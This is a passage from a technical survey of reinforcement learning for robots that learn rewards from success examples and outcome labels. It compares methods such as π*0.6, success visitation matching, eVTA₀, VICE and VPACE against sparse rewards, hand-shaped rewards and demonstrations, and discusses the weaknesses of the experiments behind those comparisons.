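Demonstrations make up for a reward that arrives only at success. PAKT's discount factor is 0.97, so a success 50 steps away has a discounted value of 0.22, and the critic can learn such values from the demonstrations before the robot has succeeded by itself. Corrections bring the robot back when it strays. A user who has only photographs of the finished task can provide neither demonstrations nor corrections, so a reward that rises gradually is still useful to them.

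### π\*0.6: predicting the time to success

Three newer methods give credit for progress by using labels that record whether each attempt succeeded. RCE was designed to work without these labels.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, trained a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. A person judges whether each attempt succeeded. The reward is then

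- −1 for every step before the last
- 0 at the end of a successful attempt
- a large penalty at the end of a failed one

In a successful attempt, the return from any moment is therefore minus the number of steps left. A second network learns to predict this return from the images and the instruction. Its prediction V measures progress, rising as the robot gets closer to finishing and dropping when the robot makes a mistake.

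To judge an action, the program compares the predictions before and after the next N steps:

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(after N steps) − V(now)

Suppose the network predicts that the robot needs another 100 steps. Ten steps later, it predicts 80. The advantage A is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, so the robot worked faster than expected. If the second prediction had been 95, A would have been −5.

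The policy trains on all the recorded actions, good and bad, each paired with a short text that labels its advantage as positive or negative. The label is positive if the action's advantage A is above a threshold chosen for the task, and human corrections are always labeled positive. When the robot works by itself, the text is always set to "positive", so the policy produces the kind of action it has learned to associate with faster progress.

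The main experiments covered folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. Each started from a policy that had already learned the task from demonstrations. Training on the robot's own attempts and the corrections more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and cut the failure rate on both by about half. Success rates reached at least 90 percent on every task except varied laundry.

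Part of this gain could come from the corrections, but two experiments used none. In the first, which involved folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts raised successes per hour by 50 percent. The second was stricter and counted a folded shirt as a success only if its collar faced up, which the starting policy often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time. Outcome labels alone can therefore remove a specific mistake, as long as the robot already succeeds some of the time.

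### Success visitation matching: comparing good and bad attempts

*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, from June 2026, stays closer to VICE. It trains a classifier to separate the states and actions in successful attempts from those in failed ones. The reward is

r(s, a) = r_out(s) + λ · clip( log( w₊(s, a) / w₋(s, a) ) )

where r_out is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. The term w₊ measures how common the state and action are in successful attempts, and w₋ how common they are in failed ones. The classifier's odds supply the ratio, and clipping keeps its logarithm within fixed limits. If a certain way of gripping a bowl is eight times as common in successful attempts, its logarithm is 2.08. With λ = 0.05, as in the main simulations, the robot earns an extra 0.10 for it.

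VICE also uses this kind of log-odds as its reward, but it compares the user's examples with everything the agent does. Here, the robot's successes count as positive examples and only its failures count as negatives, so the robot still earns reward for shelving a book correctly after it has shelved many.

The paper's proof that the extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged assumes a deterministic world, where a state from which the robot can no longer succeed never appears in a successful attempt. Every step from such a state onward earns the lowest possible bonus. A path to success earns at least as much at each step, plus 1 for completing the task, so the robot can't gain by giving up a chance of success. With randomness, a bad state can still appear in a lucky success and earn a bonus it shouldn't. The proof also assumes a separate classifier for each time step, while the experiments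 used one for all of them.

The main simulated test was to fine-tune a pretrained policy on 16 kitchen tasks, with three random seeds. The policy's initial success rates ranged from 1 to 55 percent. With either of two fine-tuning algorithms, the final rate averaged more than 80 percent in each kitchen, and the new reward beat the sparse reward and several other ways of adding intermediate rewards. A real robot arm also passed 80 percent on three tasks: putting a toy corncob in a pot, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth. With the sparse reward, the arm did not improve on the first two. Each of these rates comes from only 20 test attempts.

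In one experiment relevant to VICE's false negatives, the researchers deliberately mixed successful attempts into the negatives on a simulated can-moving task. The more they mixed in, the slower the robot learned. A related baseline, which did worse on the kitchen tasks, kept the first few successes as its only positives and, like VICE, labeled all later attempts negative, although it also received the sparse reward.

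But the outcome labels did not help when the robot learned from scratch with 200 demonstrations, where GAIL did just as well without them. An untrained policy almost never succeeds, so labeling all its attempts as failures is nearly correct at first. The paper describes its method as outperforming VICE and *MURAL*, but neither is among its baselines.

### Success probabilities learned from outcomes

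*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, from September 2026, predicts p_t, the probability at step t that the attempt will succeed. This probability has a useful property:

p_t = E[ p_{t+1} ]

Suppose the robot has just grasped a bowl and its probability of success from here is 0.6. Two times out of three, the grip turns out to be firm and the probability rises to 0.8. Otherwise the bowl slips and the probability falls to 0.2. The average is still 0.6.

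The prediction for the next step can therefore be the training target for the current step. At the last step, the target is the attempt's label, 1 for success and 0 for failure. RCE passes information backward in the same way, but only its success examples have fixed targets. Here, labeled failures also supply fixed targets of 0 that lower the predictions, and the outputs are meant to be read as probabilities.

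A simpler method would use the final label as the target at every step. The final label has the same average as the next step's probability but more noise. In the bowl example, its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, compared with 0.08 for the next step's probability. In the experiments, next-step targets produced scores that rose much more steadily over expert demonstrations, but final labels produced scores slightly closer to the actual outcomes. A correct success probability does not have to rise steadily, since an expert's chance of success may be high from the start. A steadier rise therefore does not show that a model is more accurate, though it may still indicate how useful the reward is.

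The reward model, eVTA₀, is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 1,600 simulated attempts, of which 890 succeeded. The reward at each step is p_t − 1. Subtracting 1 prevents the robot from collecting more reward by taking longer.

The researchers trained the same starting policy with four rewards, for 6,400 attempts each. On a set of ten long tasks, the success rate changed as follows:

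| Reward | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| eVTA₀ | +10.8 |
| π\*0.6's step penalty | +2.2 |
| Success or failure only | −1.4 |
| Robometer | −13.8 |

On three sets of shorter tasks, eVTA₀ raised the success rate by 5.4 to 13.8 points. Each rate comes from 500 test attempts after a single training run, so the two small changes in the table could be due to chance. The second row tests only the reward formula from Amin and colleagues, with a different learning algorithm, so it provides little evidence about their full method.

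The researchers used two tasks on a real robot arm to test whether the reward model should keep learning. The robot had to pick a carrot off a moving conveyor and place one shuttlecock on top of another. In one version, the researchers trained eVTA₀ on 50 attempts, improved the policy, collected 50 more attempts, then trained eVTA₀ and improved the policy again. In the other, they trained eVTA₀ once on all 100 attempts.

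| Task | Starting policy | Reward model trained once | Reward model updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot | 32 of 50 | 36 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Shuttlecock | 30 of 50 | 39 of 50 | 43 of 50 |

Success counts were higher with updating in both comparisons, as in VICE's 2018 results, but differences of four and six successes are small for 50 trials. The clearest gain came when the shuttlecock lay outside its usual area, where the starting policy failed all ten trials and the updated version succeeded in seven. "Demonstration-free" describes only the reward model, since the policies had first learned the two tasks from 20 and 60 demonstrations.

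### How far this is from success examples alone

All these systems use more information than the original problem allows:

| System | What a person or simulator labels | What else it starts from |
|---|---|---|
| SERL | images of success and failure | 20 demonstrations |
| PAKT | about 4,500 images of success and failure | 20 demonstrations, then corrections |
| π\*0.6 | the outcome of every attempt | pretrained model, demonstrations, corrections |
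| Success visitation matching | the outcome of every attempt | pretrained policy or 200 demonstrations |
| eVTA₀ | the outcome of every attempt | pretrained vision-language model and policy |

Of these systems, only SERL can still learn its reward from success examples alone. It does this through its VICE option, which none of its three main tasks used. VPACE, a more recent method from 2024, needs no labeled failures but does need examples of intermediate stages.

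One likely reason for the shift is that the extra labels take little effort to collect in these settings. A person often has to stay near a real robot anyway, to reset the scene or prevent damage, and can press a button after each attempt. The labels also establish whether a new outcome counts as a success when it resembles none of the success examples. Labeling takes more effort if the robot practices unattended, like the hand that Zhu and colleagues left to train overnight.

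### The same idea in language models

A language model that solves math problems often gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the same sparse reward as in robotics. To provide intermediate rewards, some methods estimate the chance of success from a half-finished solution by having the model complete it many times. If 12 of 16 completions are correct, the estimate is 0.75. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* points out that this is impractical for robots, which cannot return at will to the middle of an attempt.

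*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* is closer to VICE. Its judge learns to distinguish reference answers from the model's current ones, so the reference answers serve as the success examples and the model's own answers as the policy-visited negatives. The match is incomplete because a reference answer that includes its reasoning contains every step the model would have to produce, which makes it a demonstration and the method a form of adversarial imitation. References that gave only the final result would be more like a success example such as a photograph of a shelved book.

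Like VICE, the judge can penalize correct work. If half the reference solutions to a problem use algebra but 90 percent of the model's do, an ideal judge that weights the two sets equally scores the model's algebraic solutions at only 0.36, even when they are correct. Success visitation matching would avoid this by moving the model's correct solutions to the positive examples, but it needs a way to check which ones are correct. Its developers suggest applying it to language models as future work.

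## Success examples compared with engineered rewards and demonstrations

Researchers have mostly compared success-example methods with one another. But a user who has to specify a task may be choosing between giving success examples and writing a reward formula, detecting success with sensors or recording demonstrations. Only a few experiments inform that choice, and most of them were secondary to a paper's main results.

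### True sparse rewards

In the main VICE experiment, Fu and colleagues also trained agents on the true sparse reward, which was 1 for every step inside a goal region and 0 elsewhere. They warn that this baseline is not comparable to VICE because it observes success directly, and they include it only to show how hard the tasks are. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five trials. The values in parentheses are presumably standard deviations.

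| Task | Query | VICE | True sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | ALL | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Maze | ANY | 0.23 (0.15) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Ant | ALL | 0.64 (0.32) | 1.61 (1.35) |
| Ant | ANY | 0.62 (0.55) | 1.01 (1.55) |
| Pusher | ALL | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |
| Pusher | ANY | 0.11 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |

VICE's advantage on Pusher is unlikely to be due to chance, since the difference of 0.08 under ALL is more than five times its standard error. On Ant, the difference of 0.97 is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The large spread suggests that some ants found the goal region and others never did. Under ANY, for example, four ants that finish 0.3 from the goal and one that finishes 3.8 away would produce almost the same average and spread as those reported.

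The sparse reward did better on Maze, although that difference is also small compared with the variation in VICE's results. A point moving at random through a small maze soon reaches the goal, and after that a reward that is always correct has the advantage.

Singh and colleagues made the same comparison on their three simulated image tasks. The sparse reward solved the pushing task in only some runs, whereas VICE solved it in all five. The sparse reward also failed in most runs at opening a door and picking up a ball, where VICE-RAQ did best. VICE-RAQ's active queries gave it no unfair advantage, because the sparse reward in effect labels every step correctly. But Singh and colleagues tuned the classifier training for each of their own methods on each task, while leaving soft actor-critic, the learner that all the methods shared, at its default settings.

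The VPACE paper has a better-controlled comparison. Ablett and colleagues replaced the success examples with true sparse rewards but kept the scheduler, the auxiliary tasks and a version of the value penalty. VPACE learned the main task in both tests, unstacking and restacking blocks (Unstack-Stack) and inserting a block into a tight slot (Insert), while the agent trained on sparse rewards never completed either.

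### How an approximate reward can beat the true one

An agent with a sparse reward gets 0 whatever it does until it first succeeds. A classifier's scores are less accurate, but they can differ between failures. Suppose a classifier gives a success probability of 0.001 when the cylinder in Pusher is at its starting point, 0.01 when it is halfway to the goal and 0.1 when it is close. The sparse reward is 0 at all three positions. If the reward is instead the log of the classifier's probability, it is −6.9, −4.6 and −2.3, so it rises by 2.3 each time the cylinder reaches the next position. Feedback that guides an agent toward success in this way is called *reward shaping*.

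Shaping probably explains VICE's results, because its policy never trains directly on the success examples. As in VICE-RAQ, they influence the policy only through the classifier's scores. Mixup, which smooths those scores, helped on the door and ball tasks, where the sparse reward mostly failed, but not on pushing. This pattern fits the shaping explanation, but mixup may also have helped by making it harder for the classifier to memorize images.

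VPACE's advantage must have another source, since it has no classifier and gives every success example the same reward. VPACE trains its critic directly on the examples. Each batch contains 128 examples and 128 of the agent's own states, so the critic trains on many successes from the first update. If an agent with a sparse reward has succeeded in one step out of 10,000, only about one in 39 batches of 256 steps will contain a success. VPACE's critic can also assign higher values to states that resemble the examples before the agent has reached any of them.

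Ablett and colleagues compare this effect to the known benefit of putting demonstrations in a replay buffer. A direct test would be to give the sparse-reward agent the same 200 examples, each with its true reward. If it then performed as well as VPACE, access to the examples would explain the difference.

Shaping can also mislead. Fu and colleagues cite an older result that some kinds of shaping speed up learning without changing the best policy. The standard way to do this is to add

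γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the true reward, where Φ is any score for a state. This pays the agent for a change in the score. If the agent moves from a state with a score of 0 to a near miss with a score of 0.4, it earns about 0.4 on arrival and roughly nothing for staying. VICE pays according to the score itself at every step, so an agent may do better by staying at a near miss than by risking a move through lower-scoring states. That is a plausible reason why VICE got stuck behind a wall in *MURAL*'s maze.

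### A hand-shaped reward

For Pusher, Fu and colleagues also wrote a shaped reward by hand:

r = −0.2 · (distance from arm to cylinder) − (distance from cylinder to goal)

The first term rewards moving the arm toward the cylinder, and the second rewards pushing the cylinder toward the goal. If the arm is 0.5 from the cylinder and the cylinder is 0.3 from the goal, the reward is −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4.

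VICE performed about as well as this formula. The formula needs the cylinder's exact position, which the simulator could supply but a real camera would not. VICE needed 10,000 success states, each with an action, and outside a simulator these would be at least as hard to obtain as the cylinder's position. The comparison covers only one task and one formula, and a weight other than 0.2 might have worked better.

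*MURAL* matched or beat a reward based on straight-line distance to the goal, but that reward is a weaker baseline in a maze, where the straight line runs through walls.

### True rewards on fixed data

If success examples beat sparse rewards mainly by helping the agent find its first success, the advantage should disappear when the data already contains many successes. The offline experiments fit this prediction. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* trained the same policy learner with ORIL's learned rewards and with the true ones, which served as an upper bound. The table gives average returns on two simulated arm tasks for both versions and for the better of two behavior-cloning baselines.

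| Task | Behavior cloning | ORIL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide | 181 | 214 | 312 |
| Stack banana | 210 | 257 | 300 |

Each return counts the steps, out of 400, at which the task was complete. The object was therefore in place for 78 percent of the average sliding episode with the true reward and 54 percent with ORIL. The paper describes ORIL as closely approaching the upper bound. This is fair for stacking, where ORIL reached 86 percent of the true-reward return, but overstates its performance on sliding, where it reached 69 percent. ORIL came closer to the true-reward return on some control tasks with numerical inputs, such as walking.

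ORIL's positive examples were whole demonstrations, so the frame-label experiment by Konyushkova and colleagues is better evidence about success examples. In that experiment too, the learned reward came close to the true reward but did not beat it.

### Demonstrations as a source of reward

Both RCE and SQIL did worse when Eysenbach and colleagues replaced the success examples with states drawn at random from expert demonstrations, even though a demonstration contains more information than a success example.

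Ablett and colleagues kept VPACE's 200 success examples and added 200 steps from expert demonstrations as further positives, with the expert's actions in one version and without them in another. In both versions, the agent's best performance was lower than with success examples alone.

Their explanation is that the agent earns the same reward for an intermediate state in a demonstration as for a completed task, so it may settle for the intermediate state. Suppose that a robot has grasped a block and is holding it above a slot. This state makes up 20 percent of the demonstration data and 2 percent of the agent's own. The inserted block makes up 20 percent of the demonstration data and 0.1 percent of the agent's. Under SQIL, the average rewards are

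- holding the block: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.02) = 0.91
- block inserted: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.001) = 0.995

If an attempt to insert the block succeeds four times in five and otherwise knocks it out of reach, trying is worth about 0.8 × 0.995 = 0.80 per step, which is less than the robot earns by holding still. With success examples alone, holding the block would earn nothing, so the robot would do better by trying.

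But the reward for holding still should fall over time. Once that state makes up 60 percent of the agent's data, its reward is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and inserting the block becomes the better choice. Old data in a replay buffer delays this correction, and training may end before it happens.

Ablett and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis, and measuring how long the trained policies stay in intermediate states would test it. Another possible cause is that the added steps make up half of the positives, so the critic trains on actual successes half as often. The robot had also already learned to reach, grasp and lift from VPACE's auxiliary tasks, so the demonstrations had less to add. They might have helped plain SQIL more, since it failed on the hardest block tasks when it had only success examples.

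ORIL shows that rewards learned from whole demonstrations can work, since it beat behavior cloning on all four arm tasks. There are at least two likely reasons. Episodes counted as demonstrations only if the task was complete for at least half of their steps, so at least half of the positive examples were successes. ORIL's policy also copies recorded actions, which makes it harder to discover new ways to linger.

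How the reward uses a demonstration matters too. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) argues that rewards based on demonstrations are most valuable where exploration is difficult and the task's own reward is sparse. It covers classifier-based rewards and methods like DeepMimic, which trains simulated characters to follow a recorded motion. DeepMimic compares the character with the recording at the corresponding moment, so a character that stops partway falls behind and loses reward. A classifier that treats all demonstration states alike does not account for timing in this way.

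### Demonstrations as a source of experience

Most of the recent robot systems described earlier keep the reward separate from the demonstrations. In *PAKT*, for example, a demonstrated state with the peg still in midair receives a reward of 0 unless the classifier mistakes it for a success. The critic can therefore learn from the demonstrations without the robot earning a reward for stopping halfway.

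*Fill in the Blanks* (2025) measured how many demonstrations an agent needs when its reward is sparse. Its method, SODA, uses demonstrations to give the value function a better starting point. One successful demonstration was enough for strong performance, and using more (5, 10 or 50) sped up learning. Inefficient demonstrations also helped, although they slowed learning on a running task and slightly lowered final performance on a landing task. All the demonstrations came from agents trained with a more informative reward, so the experiment does not show how well SODA would work with demonstrations from people.

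On harder tasks, a good reward may not be enough without demonstrations. *SUN* (2026) transfers skills to a learned policy from a model-based controller that succeeds 83.76 percent of the time on average. Reinforcement learning alone almost never succeeded, whether the reward was simple or designed for the system. Even with the designed reward, removing the policy's initial training by behavior cloning left the agent stuck in the early stages of the tasks.

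*ReSkill* (2026) compares having one demonstration with having none. Its agent writes a program for a robot and revises it after failures. With the demonstration, the agent first succeeded sooner on tasks with several stages, but not on simple stacking. Its first success at stacking blocks took 0.7 hours with the demonstration and 0.5 hours without it. For stacking bowls, it took 2.9 hours with the demonstration and 0.5 hours without it.

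| Task | Best result with a demonstration | Best result without |
|---|---|---|
| Build a tower | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Sort objects by class | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Stack blocks | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Stack bowls | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Both columns add up to 29 successes out of 32. The demonstration did not consistently shorten the time to a reliable program either. For the tower, the first version to pass all eight development tests took 4.5 hours with a demonstration and 4.2 hours without. For stacking blocks, it took 2.1 hours with a demonstration and 3.2 hours without. *ReSkill* does not use success examples as a reward, so it is only indirect evidence about them. But its results suggest that a demonstration helps mainly in finding a first success on a long task, which is also where an agent with only success examples has the most trouble.

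### Weaknesses of these comparisons

Most of the simulated comparisons used five training runs per method, and ORIL's used three. If two methods were equally good, all five runs of one would beat all five runs of the other by chance once in 252 comparisons, or once in 20 with three runs each. Small numbers of runs are still common. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots using only rewards from a video-language model, used three runs per task in simulation and one on real robots.

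The researchers were also testing their own methods. Eysenbach and colleagues chose the hardest tasks that either RCE or one of its competitors could learn. Some of these, such as hammering, qualified only because RCE could learn them, since no other method made progress. The results probably overstate how often RCE would win on tasks chosen in advance, though this does not make them wrong. SQIL also did much better when Ablett and colleagues reran the comparison, which shows how much a baseline's performance can depend on who implements it.

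In most of the simulated comparisons, no user collected the success examples. A program generated RCE's Sawyer examples, which covered the range of successful positions more evenly than a person's photographs would. For VPACE's block tasks, Ablett and colleagues used the final states of existing expert trajectories, so an expert policy had to solve the task first.

Equal numbers of success examples and demonstration steps can take different amounts of effort to collect. The 200 trajectory steps added to VPACE's data cover only 40 seconds of behavior, at five steps per second, while the 200 success examples came from the ends of many trajectories. Examples took much less effort to collect on the real arm, which a person moved by hand to successful positions. A fairer test would allow the same amount of a person's time for each kind of supervision.

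Returns can also hide whether a robot completed its task. On RCE's drawer task, a policy that always opens the drawer halfway can earn the same return as one that opens it fully half the time, although the first never completes the task. Ablett and colleagues reported only returns for the Sawyer and robot-hand tasks because those simulations did not record success.

Success rates depend on how researchers define success. *SOLE-R1* counts an attempt as successful if the robot meets the condition at any step, so briefly lifting an object and then dropping it still counts. Singh and colleagues required the ball to finish within 3 centimeters of its target. The first definition suits a policy trained to make an event happen once, and the second suits a policy that has learned to stay in a successful state.

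A policy that scores well in a simulator may not work on a real robot. Some policies threw the hammer or hit the door handle without grasping it. The original simulations allowed such coarse movements because the agent could specify absolute positions for the hand. Ablett and colleagues created versions in which each action moved the hand relative to its current position, and the policies learned more skillful behavior.

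Success examples do not discourage such shortcuts, because a picture of a nail in a board does not show how the nail got there. A demonstration shows the hand holding the hammer, so a reward learned from it could penalize throwing. Demonstrations therefore have an advantage when how a task is done matters, though neither return nor success rate would measure it.
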